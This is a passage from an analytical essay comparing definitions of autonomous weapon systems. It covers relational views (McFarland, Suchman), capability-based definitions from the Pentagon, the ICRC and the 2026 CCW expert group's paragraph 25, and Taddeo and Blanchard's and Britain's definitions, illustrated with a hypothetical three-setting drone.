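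McFarland's vocabulary has shifted a little, though. In the book's introduction, he describes autonomy as "an abstract capability" that any type of weapon system might have, which sounds like the capability view. He also focuses mainly on selecting and engaging targets, and considers navigation and other functions only so far as they contribute to those two. The capability view need not conflict with seeing autonomy as the handing over of decisions. The software's ability to take over a decision can be a capability of the machine, and it can matter legally because of who would otherwise have made that decision.

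McFarland's conclusions also differ in tone. In 2016 he suggested that existing law may be limited in how well it can regulate soldiers' altered relationship with their weapons. By 2020, according to Westphal's review of the book, he mainly concluded that this law "presents no impenetrable barriers" to developing and using autonomous weapons. Both conclusions can be true, because a law can permit something it was not designed to handle. McFarland takes no side on whether states should build such weapons.

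### People and machines as one arrangement

Suchman is an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Weber is a scholar of science and technology studies. In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), they set out to strengthen the case against automating weapons further. They argue that people bring automation about through particular practices and can intervene in those practices. They reject the view that automation is an inevitable advance that people can only watch.

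Suchman and Weber also reject the idea that autonomy resides inside a thing. The Enlightenment tradition placed it inside the individual who reasons and acts. In cybernetics, the study of control through feedback that took shape in the 1940s, control belongs to a whole system. A thermostat, a heater and a room, for example, form a loop that keeps the temperature steady. In behaviour-based robotics, which builds robots from simple reactions to their surroundings, a robot's path likewise depends on the floor as well as the program. But Suchman and Weber argue, in the draft quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, that both fields repeated parts of the Enlightenment view when they designed supposedly intelligent, autonomous machines, treating autonomy as a property of the machine itself.

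Suchman and Weber closely examine a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems, which describes progress from automatic systems that need human control to autonomous ones that make decisions without human interaction. In that description, autonomy is something the machine acquires as the person withdraws. Drawing on feminist theory and studies of technology, they propose instead that agency, the power to act, results from the practices that join people to machines or distinguish them from each other.

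Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, put the same idea to delegates at the UN talks, calling autonomy a capacity that "particular configurations of people and technologies" enable. She meant this to apply to human beings too. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, similarly observes that machines are not autonomous in the human sense, but questions whether humans are either.

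This changes the description of the drone even in setting 1. The operator approves every strike, but sees the valley only through the drone's camera and sorts the vehicles into categories that somebody else supplied. Suchman's example is the "signature strike", in which data analysis produced a profile of typical terrorist behaviour and matched it to people on the ground. A person might approve such a strike without having helped decide what an enemy looks like. That person is "in the loop", but the phrase leaves out most of what determined the target.

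Suchman and Weber want analysts to accept that human and machine agency are inseparable in modern warfare, but they do not conclude that responsibility is lost in the arrangement. They also want analysts to mark out the human part for law and politics. These demands are in tension, but Suchman and Weber argue that a distinction made by people can still have real effects, which is true of national borders.

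### Does "autonomous" still pick anything out?

Both accounts trace a machine's conduct back to people. Suchman and Thimm (2024) titled their interview *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans*. A sceptic could argue from this that no weapon is autonomous and we should stop using the word, because the drone in setting 3 carries out a human decision just as a bullet does.

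McFarland can reply that no legally regulated decision remains once a soldier fires at a particular truck, but when the operator launches the drone in setting 3, nobody has yet chosen which vehicle it will hit. The programmer's rule will determine that. "Autonomous" can describe this difference without implying that the drone is free of human influence.

The reply depends on what counts as a decision, and McFarland acknowledges that this raises further questions. A pressure mine, for example, contains no computer, so it does not "decide" in his sense, but the soldier who buried it gave up the same choice of victim as the drone's operator did. His reasoning about who controls the choice therefore applies to the mine, even though his definition of a decision excludes it. In the book he leaves anti-personnel mines for separate study because, he says, they have their own special rules.

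Suchman's reply is also surprisingly conventional. She told the delegates that autonomous weapons could be defined as those that fully automate the identification, selection and engagement of targets. Her concern is whether the automation rules out deliberate, accountable human intervention. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), she cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who ranks forms of human control and considers it inadequate when a person has only a limited time to veto an attack. Settings 2 and 3 both fail that standard. The drone in setting 3 remains tied to the people who built and launched it, but those ties don't let anyone consider the vehicle it is about to hit.

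According to a New York Times report quoted in Geographical Imaginations, a B-1 bomber launched an American anti-ship missile in a test off southern California. The pilots directed the missile at first, but halfway to the target it cut communication, picked one of three ships, and struck an unmanned 260-foot freighter. The Pentagon called the missile only semi-autonomous and argued that people were sufficiently represented in its targeting decisions.

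McFarland would need to know what the crew had already decided. If they had approved all three ships as targets, the missile's choice among them mattered less than if one might have been a ferry. The missile's manufacturer and the agency that first developed it declined to explain how the missile selects a target, because the information was secret. From Suchman's standpoint, the analysis should include this secrecy, since it is part of the arrangement and limits who can hold anyone to account for the missile's choice.

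### Where does the arrangement end?

If the unit of analysis is the whole arrangement, setting 3 includes the drone, the operator, the map, the programmer, the commander, the manufacturer, the defence ministry and the voters. Setting 1 includes all of them too. An objector may say that an arrangement that includes everything cannot explain why the two settings differ.

Suchman's word "configuration" offers an answer because it covers how the parts connect as well as what they are. When the commander changes the setting, the ministry and the manufacturer remain part of the configuration, but the operator's judgement is no longer linked to a particular vehicle. The settings can be compared in this way even if the list of parts is long.

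The lack of a clear boundary around the system does more harm when somebody asks who is to blame. Kropp and Renner (2026), who study therapy rather than weapons, argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that responsibility arises within the relations between people and machines and cannot belong to separate actors. A war crimes court could do little with that argument, since it has to convict or acquit a person. Suchman's position is easier to use. According to the publisher's description of her book *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she calls for expanding the unit of analysis while recognising that "cuts or boundaries" are inevitable. An analyst may then stop at the operator to ask who could have prevented a strike, and go on to the ministry to ask who bought a drone without a radio link, but cannot present either stopping point as the natural edge of the system.

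In her 2025 chapter, Suchman asks whether human control should extend to the decision to go to war, and she counts among the relevant humans everyone in whose name a state fights. Her example is Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ who in 2003 leaked a US National Security Agency request for help in spying on UN delegates before a vote on invading Iraq. Suchman suggests that control might include refusing to deploy a weapon at all because the war is illegal.

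Suchman wants to cross the traditional boundary between the law on starting wars and the law on fighting them. McFarland's book keeps to it and assumes that the state using the weapon is entitled to use force. His choice seems better for understanding autonomy. A government can start an illegal war with hand-aimed rifles, so the wrong that Gun tried to prevent would have been the same without automation. Suchman could answer that automation makes wars easier to start and harder to question, but that is a claim about its political effects and would need its own evidence.

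His boundary is also imprecise. He includes other functions when they contribute to selecting a target, but functions contribute to different degrees. The surveillance software that labels a barracks contributes a great deal, a cargo helicopter that delivers the drone's fuel contributes very little, and a weather forecast used to decide which valley the drone is sent to is somewhere in between. The test of a legally regulated decision helps, since the law regulates what an army attacks, not how it forecasts the weather. But a lawyer must still judge how far back from the attack that decision began.

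### Can a programmer make the operator's decision?

The two accounts differ most on whether anyone still makes the decision after the transfer. McFarland describes control of a decision passing from one set of people to another, as though the programmer now makes the choice that the operator used to make. Suchman's argument implies that in many cases nobody makes that choice any more.

Suchman's argument depends on a difference between how people and machines follow rules. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, but no treaty lists the signs that tell them apart. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Suchman holds that such rules are vague for good reason, because the people who apply them are supposed to judge each situation as they find it. A machine's designers, however, must specify beforehand the conditions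 under which it should act. A condition such as "tracked vehicle with a hot engine" replaces the operator's judgement with the programmer's cruder one about a class of vehicles, and nobody considers whether a particular tractor is a lawful target.

Suchman argues that testing cannot close the gap. She borrows a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, when he criticised American plans for a shield against nuclear missiles. Engineers can check that software follows its specification, but they can learn whether the specification suits the conditions the software will meet only from repeated trials in realistic conditions or from experience of its use. Suchman thinks neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. The drone may pass every test of its limits on heat and shape and still fly into a valley full of tractors that fall within those limits.

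Suchman also predicts that machines will not acquire the necessary judgement, but this is the weaker part of her case. She made the prediction in 2016, arguing that no research result suggested otherwise, and repeated it in 2025. Over that period, software that interprets images and text without a hand-written rule for each case improved a great deal. Her reply that learning systems still depend on data in specified formats is less persuasive now that some of them accept almost any picture or sentence. Her point about who decides does not depend on the prediction, because even with better software, the programmer would not be the person who judged this tractor.

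McFarland could accept that the programmer's decision is more general and deny that this makes it unlawful. The commander and the operator also make general decisions, about the area, the time and the type of target. Those may be enough to ensure that only military vehicles meet the description in an empty desert, but they would not be enough on the edge of a farming town. The law can then hold people responsible for the decisions they did make, including the decision to launch near the town.

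Suchman accepts that some rules can be handed over to machines. Her argument excludes defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an incoming uncrewed device. For a gun that shoots down missiles, the programmer's description and the operator's judgement would nearly always pick out the same objects. She and McFarland disagree about weapons that attack people and the vehicles and buildings they occupy, where the description and the judgement can differ. Suchman concludes that states should prohibit such weapons, whereas McFarland finds nothing in existing law that rules them out in general.

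## Autonomous weapons as a category defined by capability

McFarland and Suchman both start from an attack and ask whose decisions shaped it. A lawyer who has to approve the imagined drone before the army buys it has no attack to examine yet, only the machine, its manual and some test results. On the capability view, these are enough for her to determine whether the drone is an autonomous weapon.

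The official definitions based on capability differ by only a few words, but a weapon can meet one definition without meeting another.

### The Pentagon's two classes

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the original directive the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. After proposing his three-dimensional scheme, he worked in the Pentagon office that wrote the revision. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still gives the 2023 text as the Pentagon's definition.

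The directive also has a class of semi-autonomous weapon systems, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) includes "fire and forget" missiles in this class because a person identifies the target and the missile then engages it on its own.

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they can do, and semi-autonomous weapons by what somebody intends them to do. An army that bought the drone for use in setting 1 might argue that it intends the drone to engage only what the operator picks, which would make it semi-autonomous. But the drone can also hunt alone, which makes it autonomous. The overlap disappears if the designer's intention is the one that counts, because the designer built settings 2 and 3 on purpose. The two definitions by themselves don't settle whose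 intention counts.

Calling a weapon autonomous does not make it illegal. Horowitz stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a human in the loop. For some autonomous weapons, it requires two extra reviews by senior officials, one before the weapon enters the acquisition process and one before the armed forces field it. Both reviews take place before the weapon has been used in battle, so the officials need a definition that does not depend on a record of its use.

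Horowitz treats the Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, as an existing autonomous weapon. A person normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic mode only when there are more incoming threats than a human can track. The Phalanx still doesn't need the extra reviews, because the directive exempts purely defensive systems. The category is therefore wider than the rule that goes with it. Norway later recommended much the same approach in Geneva. Its delegate saw no harm in a definition that covered such guns, since they raise no particular concerns about human control.

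### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC developed its definition by considering tasks. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), which reports on an expert meeting of March 2016, describes growing autonomy in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, and uses experience with existing weapons as a guide to where limits should be set. The ICRC now describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention.

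Unlike the Pentagon's wording, the ICRC's mentions neither activation nor an operator. The ICRC plainly means intervention after someone has activated the weapon, since it counts landmines as autonomous weapons. If programming or building a weapon counted as intervention, no weapon would meet the definition.

The ICRC's August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* supported the expert group's draft definition, which uses the word "can". It called the draft a "workable and principled definition" on which all the later provisions depended, and urged states not to narrow it.

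### Paragraph 25

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Paragraph 25 characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems. Pakistan's delegate had insisted that a characterisation is not a definition, and that it describes the systems under discussion without itself forbidding or permitting anything.

The table compares three versions of the opening sentence. The first comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December. Sari quotes the June draft in his paper and the adopted sentence on EJIL: Talk!

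| Part of the sentence | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | The same | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
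| The effect | Nothing | Nothing | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The person | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human operating the system" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Paragraph 25 lists three tasks, while the Pentagon and the ICRC list two. The tasks are joined by "and", so a weapon must perform all of them, and each added task makes the category smaller. A version of the drone that could only choose among vehicles its operator had already identified might meet a two-task definition, but it would not meet this one. Norway's delegate called it a big concession to accept identification as an additional requirement rather than an alternative.

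South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", to add some certainty and reliability. Norway sympathised but pointed out that this would exclude weapons too crude to identify anything positively, which are the more worrying kind. Capability definitions should therefore describe what a machine attempts without its operator, rather than what it does well.

The part about the person changed more than it seems to. In December the operator had to stay out of "the execution of these tasks", so an operator who merely steered the drone while it chose and struck a target would not have taken it out of the category. The adopted sentence refers to intervention in general. One could now argue that steering is intervention, though it would be odd if holding the joystick made a self-targeting weapon non-autonomous. (The change from "human" to "human being" is purely grammatical. The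 US delegate said that "human" was generally an adjective and that using it as a noun was awkward.)

### Loss of life and the purpose of a design

States argued longer about whether to mention death. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate on 31 August, Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention causing a person's death, and the United States, India and Israel proposed "with lethal force". Norway objected that under Russia's approach nobody could tell whether a weapon belonged in the category until someone had fired it and seen the effects. Austria added that "lethal" is not a category in the law of war.

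On its own, the adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", has the weakness that Norway described. If the drone destroyed an empty lorry, it would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon in that use. A sub-paragraph in the December draft dealt with this by keeping a system in the category even when someone used it only to damage objects or injure people.

States also disagreed over the word "can". Israel wanted to replace it with "is designed to", arguing that weapons law usually defines weapons by their design, which shows what they are for. India also preferred "is designed to" but did not insist on it. China wanted the definition to cover only systems that are both designed to kill people and able to do so.

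Norway replied that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, such as an explosion, which users can turn to different purposes, rather than specifically to kill people. It called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". Switzerland feared that the new wording would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Suppose the drone's maker describes it in the brochure as a remotely piloted aircraft and labels setting 3 "for testing only". The brochure is evidence under a design test that the drone is not an autonomous weapon, but it is irrelevant under a capability test.

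The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, settled both points on 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report. His remarks are recorded in a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. He said the group had worked on the understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. He also said the characterisation depends on "what a system is capable of doing", not on its primary function or the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them.

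This answers Norway's objection about death. The drone qualifies because it could kill, even if it has only ever hit empty lorries.

No delegate disputed the statement before the chair suspended the meeting. Türkiye spoke, mainly to record that it regarded the whole text as non-binding and paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to change. A chair's oral statement does not bind states, and the report is not a treaty. But a state that wants "designed to" in a future treaty will have to reopen a question the group has already answered on the record.

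### A class of targets or a particular group

One question is whether a system belongs in the category when people choose the target and the machine only carries out the attack. In December, a short sub-paragraph stated only that a system stays in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. By 31 August this had become two sentences, labelled 25(a), and most of that day's disagreement was about how they fit together.

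The first sentence keeps a system in the category even if a person has designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets". Brazil understood the second sentence as a way to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, which armies have long had.

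Pakistan's delegate saw a contradiction, arguing that in practice people determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tracked vehicles in the valley" counts as a specific group, the second sentence negates the first, and the category excludes the weapons that led states to start talks. The ICRC had the same worry about an operator who selects "tanks" and leaves the weapon to find one. Pakistan preferred to delete the mention of groups, while the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that people must have picked out each object in the group.

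The chair kept "specific group of targets" but recorded that it means a group the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they identified. A system that itself determines which objects to attack within a category or class comes under the first sentence, so it remains in the category of autonomous weapons.

If the drone's operator sees five missile launchers parked beside a bridge and sends the drone to destroy those five, she has chosen a specific group. If she loads the file for tracked vehicles and marks the valley on the map, she has chosen a class. In a harder, intermediate case, she knows from a report that an enemy company of about a dozen vehicles has entered the valley. She tells the drone to attack "the company", which it can recognise only as tracked vehicles with hot engines. A sensible test is whether her choice settles, for any given vehicle, whether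 it is a target. Her order excludes a farmer's tractor, but the drone has no way to apply that exclusion. The drone therefore received a class, and her choice should count as one under the chair's reading.

Brazil raised a problem that his distinction does not solve. An operator may pick a particular lorry and send a weapon that can search for it for hours or even days. By the time the weapon finds it, the army using the lorry may have returned it to a farmer. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. Switzerland supported the idea, and Norway called it promising. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to wording about "the moment of engagement" during the same session, saying the essential question was who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon strikes it. The chair's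 statement of 4 September does not mention time.

That delegation's objection is sound if the definition is only meant to establish who chose. But Scharre and Horowitz used time and area to decide whether a weapon chooses at all. A choice made two days before the strike also gives people much less control than one made two minutes before. Norway accepted the exclusion as a compromise but warned that systems with long running times or wide search areas also raise concerns about human judgement.

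### Why a category, and why "can"

The best reason to define autonomous weapons, even though regulating only attacks would avoid these difficulties, is that a lot of law has to work when there is no attack to examine. States bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I must review new weapons while they are studying, developing or acquiring them. The lawyer reviewing the drone can read its software and run tests to establish that it is capable of attacking alone, but she can't establish whether an operator will leave it in setting 3 five years from now.

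The capability test is also hard to evade. If "autonomous" described only a weapon's current use, a government could answer every complaint by saying that its forces keep the drone in setting 2, where an operator supervises it. Outsiders could rarely check this, because the setting is chosen in a menu, the government holds the logs, and wreckage may not show whether anyone had a veto. Even a true statement could become false if an enemy jammed the radio. The drone has the capability in every setting, and anyone who captures or inspects a working one can look for it.

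A drone still in a factory or a shipping container has no operator and is not selecting targets. If the category included only weapons that are currently selecting their own targets, a rule against making or selling autonomous weapons would never apply to anything. The ICRC warns that armed groups and states may acquire or modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons and misuse them. The seller's intended use offers little protection, because the buyer can ignore it.

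States have so far made limited use of this advantage in regulating manufacture and exports. The group kept the category but dropped much of the text that would have applied it to these activities. The December draft included a duty to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that armies could not use lawfully. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph that had developed from this duty. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia would have liked the text to cover transfers and the risk of diversion. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version does not mention design or development.

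The definition does not have to be narrow or perfect. Norway argued that it is easier to narrow a broad category later, once the rules take shape, than to widen a narrow one. Sub-paragraph (c) leaves room for this by allowing states to modify the characterisation and exclude certain types of system. The risk is that states may refuse to accept strict rules for such a broad category. Commenting on the text as a whole, Ukraine warned that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on states' readiness to accept it.

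### The relation inside the category

Even definitions based on capability describe a relation between a machine and a person. The Congressional Research Service (2021) noted that the principal characteristic of the Pentagon's 2012 definition was the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. If the phrase "without further intervention by an operator" did not refer to an operator, the definition would no longer distinguish an autonomous weapon from any other weapon that hits targets.

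In the four-place formula, A(x, y, z, c), write *o* for whoever operates the system after activation and *T* for the three critical functions together. The two rival readings are then:

- *Does:* A(x, o, T, c) is true for the conditions *c* in which someone is using the weapon.
- *Can:* A(x, o, T, c) is true for at least one *c* in a set *K* of conditions that count.

The result now depends on how large *K* is. Two variants of the imagined drone serve as comparisons. The locked drone has all three settings, but the maker has disabled settings 2 and 3 and keeps the unlock code. The simple drone has the same camera and computer but no software for choosing targets. All three drones are flying in setting 1.

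| Conditions that count (*K*) | Imagined drone | Locked drone | Simple drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the setting in use | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Any setting the operator can choose | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Anything the maker's code can unlock | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Anything new software could add | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

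The first row is the "does" reading, which is the "can" reading with *K* limited to a single case, so the two sides disagree about how far to look beyond the present use. The last row is too broad to be useful because it would cover almost any armed drone with a decent camera and computer.

A sensible definition belongs somewhere in the middle, but "is capable of" does not specify where. The present tense suggests the system as it stands, which excludes software that nobody has written. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the locked drone. A design test would count it, since the maker built the extra settings, but the chair's statement rules that test out. Concern about modification and misuse is a reason to include the drone, because the code that unlocks it could leak. But treating it as an ordinary remote-controlled weapon would give makers a reason to fit good locks.

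The exclusion in 25(a) is also hard to reconcile with the word "can". The opening sentence describes what a system is able to do, but the exclusion describes what people do in planning or carrying out an attack. Suppose the operator sends the imagined drone against those five launchers on Monday and against any tracked vehicle on Tuesday. Read alone, the exclusion puts the drone outside the category on Monday but not on Tuesday, as the relational view would predict. The chair's insistence that capability is what matters suggests a different reading, in which the exclusion covers only systems that can attack nothing except what people have specifically chosen. That reading is more consistent and preserves the advantages of a category. But the exclusion's wording does not require it, so an army that wanted to keep its drones out of the category on most days could argue for the first reading.

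### Sari's objections

Writing on EJIL: Talk!, Sari calls paragraph 25 a mixed success. He is most troubled by "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated". He reads the earlier phrase as limiting the category to parts that a weapon cannot work without. That would include a launcher but not a military weather station, because a missile battery can fire without the station's data. The chair told delegates that the new words convey the same meaning and avoid terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, since things can operate together without anyone having built them for each other.

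In the networks he has in mind, one sensor captures an image, a program elsewhere analyses it, and a weapon acts on the result. A balloon might supply the image today and a satellite tomorrow. The combination that makes up the autonomous weapon would then change with circumstances and could not always be known in advance. This weakens the best argument for having a category, which was that a lawyer could examine the weapon before its use. She could still inspect a component such as the drone, but not a combination that forms later and lasts only minutes.

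Delegates had anticipated part of this problem, though they blamed different words. Israel objected that "functionally integrated" might cover outside sources of information that are not really part of a weapon, and proposed "integral" components instead. The United States suggested components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to attack. India worried about the effect on civilian research, since many of the components have more peaceful uses than military ones. If Sari is right, the compromise worsened the problem Israel described.

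Russia's concern shows why the group could not simply limit the category to single machines. It wanted to cover systems whose parts are in separate units. Otherwise, an army could put the camera and the target-choosing software on one aircraft and the missile on another, and then claim to own no autonomous weapon. Sari concedes that a wide approach is not necessarily a flaw. Reviewing components is more difficult than accepting the idea of a distributed weapon. A future treaty could count the balloon as part of the weapon when investigators examine a strike, without requiring a weapons review of every balloon maker's product.

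In his working paper on target selection, Sari examines the verb "select", which all these definitions share. To select is to choose among alternatives by some criteria, but he finds no authoritative account of where selecting a target begins and ends. Under NATO's procedures, staff select targets through a long process, repeatedly narrowing a pool of candidates. He expects autonomous weapons to do only some of that work for the foreseeable future, mostly near the end, when an object must be matched against a profile that people supplied.

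Whether the category has any members depends on whether "selecting" includes the earlier human steps. If it does, no existing or likely weapon selects its targets without a person, and the category is empty. If it covers only the last step, the machine does select by itself, but only because the definition leaves out what people contributed. The first sentence of 25(a) in effect takes the second option, since a system can still belong to the category when people supply the profile. The category therefore has some members, though this does not settle the harder cases.

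In one such case, Horowitz imagines a new air-to-air missile that the pilot cannot recall after launch, and that then switches on its seeker and uses image recognition to find a target. He compares it with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and considers the smarter seeker the only difference. On the narrow reading of "select", it is hard to see why the new missile should be autonomous if the old one is not. Scharre and Horowitz had earlier answered that pilots use tactics to make sure that only the intended aircraft are in view. But this describes what pilots do, and it is not obvious how a test of the weapon's capability could take it into account.

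The distinction between a class and a chosen target also affects an existing legal duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An operator who sends a missile at a particular lorry can check that lorry first. If she sends the drone after tanks as a class, she can check that tanks in general are lawful targets and that her map shows no farms, but she cannot check the vehicle it will hit.

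Sari reads the ICRC as suggesting that people must complete this verification before launch. He argues that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fulfil it when activating such a weapon. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and picking out the individual target, so people and the machine may each do part of it. If the ICRC is right, an army may have to limit such a weapon to places where everything that fits the profile is a lawful target. On Sari's view, the army has to explain who or what completes the verification after launch, which may be harder still when the drone has no radio.

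He concludes that drafters have paid too much attention to the words joining "identify", "select" and "engage", and too little to how the operator and the system divide the work. This is close to the relational view, but he can still keep the category. A drafter could express the division of work as a capability, by defining an autonomous weapon as one capable of attacking an object that no person has individually picked out. The imagined drone would meet that definition even in its crate, while a missile that can only follow the lorry its operator chose would not.

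## Definitions based on the machine's workings, and definitions made for a purpose

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon by what it does without a person, regardless of how it does it, so a pressure mine and a drone that learns from its mistakes can both meet the definition. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that such definitions miss a key characteristic of newer weapons. They collected twelve definitions that states and international bodies had issued by 2020. Four characteristics recurred: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. Only the definitions from France and China mentioned learning.

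### States and rules

Taddeo and Blanchard take their main terms from computer science. A machine's *internal state* is its configuration at a given moment, and a *transition rule* determines which state comes next.

A simple thermostat has two states, heating and off. It starts heating when the room falls below 19 degrees, switches off above 21, and stays in its current state in between. You can't tell from a reading of 20 degrees alone whether it is heating or off. If *s* is the present state and *i* the temperature reading, the next state is *f*(*s*, *i*), where *f* is the rule.

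A second thermostat starts with the same rule but also records how warm the room gets after it switches the heating off. The radiators stay hot and the room reaches 22 degrees, so the thermostat lowers its switch-off point from 21 to 20. The room then stops warming at 21. Both thermostats change their state, but only the second changes its rule, *f*.

Taddeo and Blanchard's definition has three requirements:

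- The system is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, in a changing environment and without another agent's direct intervention.
- People deploy it to exert kinetic (physical) force against an object or a person.
- To that end it can "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention.

The system may also be able to change its transition rules, but it doesn't have to. People may be in, on or out of the loop. An autonomous weapon is lethal if its goal is to use force against human beings.

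The imagined drone, with its fixed limits on heat and shape, moves between states such as searching, tracking and attacking. For Taddeo and Blanchard, rule-based systems can count as autonomous as well as learning ones, so the drone qualifies even though it doesn't learn. They class a landmine as merely automatic because it pursues no goal and only reacts to the person who steps on it.

That line is harder to draw than Taddeo and Blanchard suggest. One of the accounts they rely on, by Floridi and Sanders, requires an autonomous machine to change state "without direct response to interaction". A thermostat that responds only to temperature fails this test, while one that switches to a night setting by its own clock passes. But Taddeo and Blanchard's definition rules out only intervention by another agent, and a cold room is not an agent. The first thermostat is therefore autonomous under their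 definition if we grant that it has the goal of keeping the room warm. Whether a simple mechanism has a goal depends largely on how we choose to describe it.

### Autonomy under human control

Under this definition, a weapon can be fully autonomous while people control it, because autonomy concerns whether another agent has to intervene, while control concerns how people deploy the machine. The drone in setting 2 is both autonomous and supervised. The drone in setting 1 can also qualify if it identifies a vehicle by itself and then waits for approval, because the definition joins the three tasks with "or" and the drone has done one of them alone. The expert group's paragraph 25 joins the tasks with "and".

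Taddeo and Blanchard separate autonomy from human control for practical reasons. How much control people should keep is a moral and political question, and it remains open no matter how capable machines become. If "autonomous" meant "uncontrolled", a government could also argue that no such weapon exists yet, so there is nothing to regulate. They cite a 2017 Russian paper as an example of this tactic.

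Two changes to the drone show how Taddeo and Blanchard's definition differs from the relational view. In the first, the operator switches from setting 1 to setting 3, and the software stays the same. On the relational view, the drone becomes autonomous from her in selecting targets because her role has changed. Taddeo and Blanchard would see the same autonomous machine under less control. In the second, engineers install software that revises its own targeting rules, and the drone stays in setting 1. On the relational view, who does what has not changed, because the operator still approves every strike. Scharre and Horowitz would record the new software under machine sophistication. Taddeo and Blanchard would see a machine that has gained an important ability. They have a point, because an operator who approves a target today may not know that the software changed its rules last night for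 what counts as a tank.

Taddeo and Blanchard's definition still contains a relation, because it refers to "another agent", and it draws on Castelfranchi's relational account. In the four-place formula, they put every other agent in the place for the person, and changing state to reach a goal in the place for the task. They deny that the operator's role on a given day determines whether the weapon is autonomous.

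### Britain's "higher-level intent"

Britain once used a much stricter definition of autonomy. The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. A system that followed predefined rules was only "automated", since anyone who knew the rules could predict its output. Britain was already using similar wording for autonomous systems in 2011, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*

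A commander might tell an aircraft that is autonomous in this sense to keep the enemy from crossing a river before Thursday, and leave it to work out whether to attack the bridge or the fuel lorries. The imagined drone can't interpret an order like that, so it is automated even in setting 3, when nobody can call it back.

The same document stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that such systems did not exist and perhaps never would. A promise to forgo them therefore gave up very little. Article 36's *Shifting definitions?* (2018) objected that such assurances could appear progressive without limiting what Britain developed. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords committee called the technical bar very high and possibly unattainable. The bar looks more attainable now that software can accept a goal in ordinary language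 and plan its own steps, but a weapons inspector would still have no agreed test for whether the software *understands* the goal.

The Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* replaced the document in 2022 and adopted NATO's definitions. NATO defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals" within defined parameters, using acquired knowledge and a changing picture of its situation, and whose course of action may be unpredictable. This definition no longer requires understanding or intent, but it still defines autonomy by how the machine works. The ministry, however, described *fully* autonomous weapons as systems with no human involvement at all, a description that hardly any system could meet.

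In December 2023 the Lords committee urged the UK government to adopt a definition close to the Pentagon's, along with a second one for "partially" autonomous weapons. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the government declined to adopt any official definition. It feared that campaigners for a ban would use one as their starting point, and it objected that a system prevented from acting autonomously in practice might be banned because of its "underlying system potential". This is the relational objection to the capability view, and it would protect an army that kept its drones in setting 1.

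Britain now defines full autonomy by the part people play. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the UK Government described fully autonomous weapons as operating "without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. This wording could permit setting 3 if officials decide that marking the map and loading the target file is appropriate involvement for an empty desert. That flexibility may soon matter, because MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) reports that, under a British investment plan of June 2026, some weapons would strike without a person authorising each strike.

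### A base definition with modules

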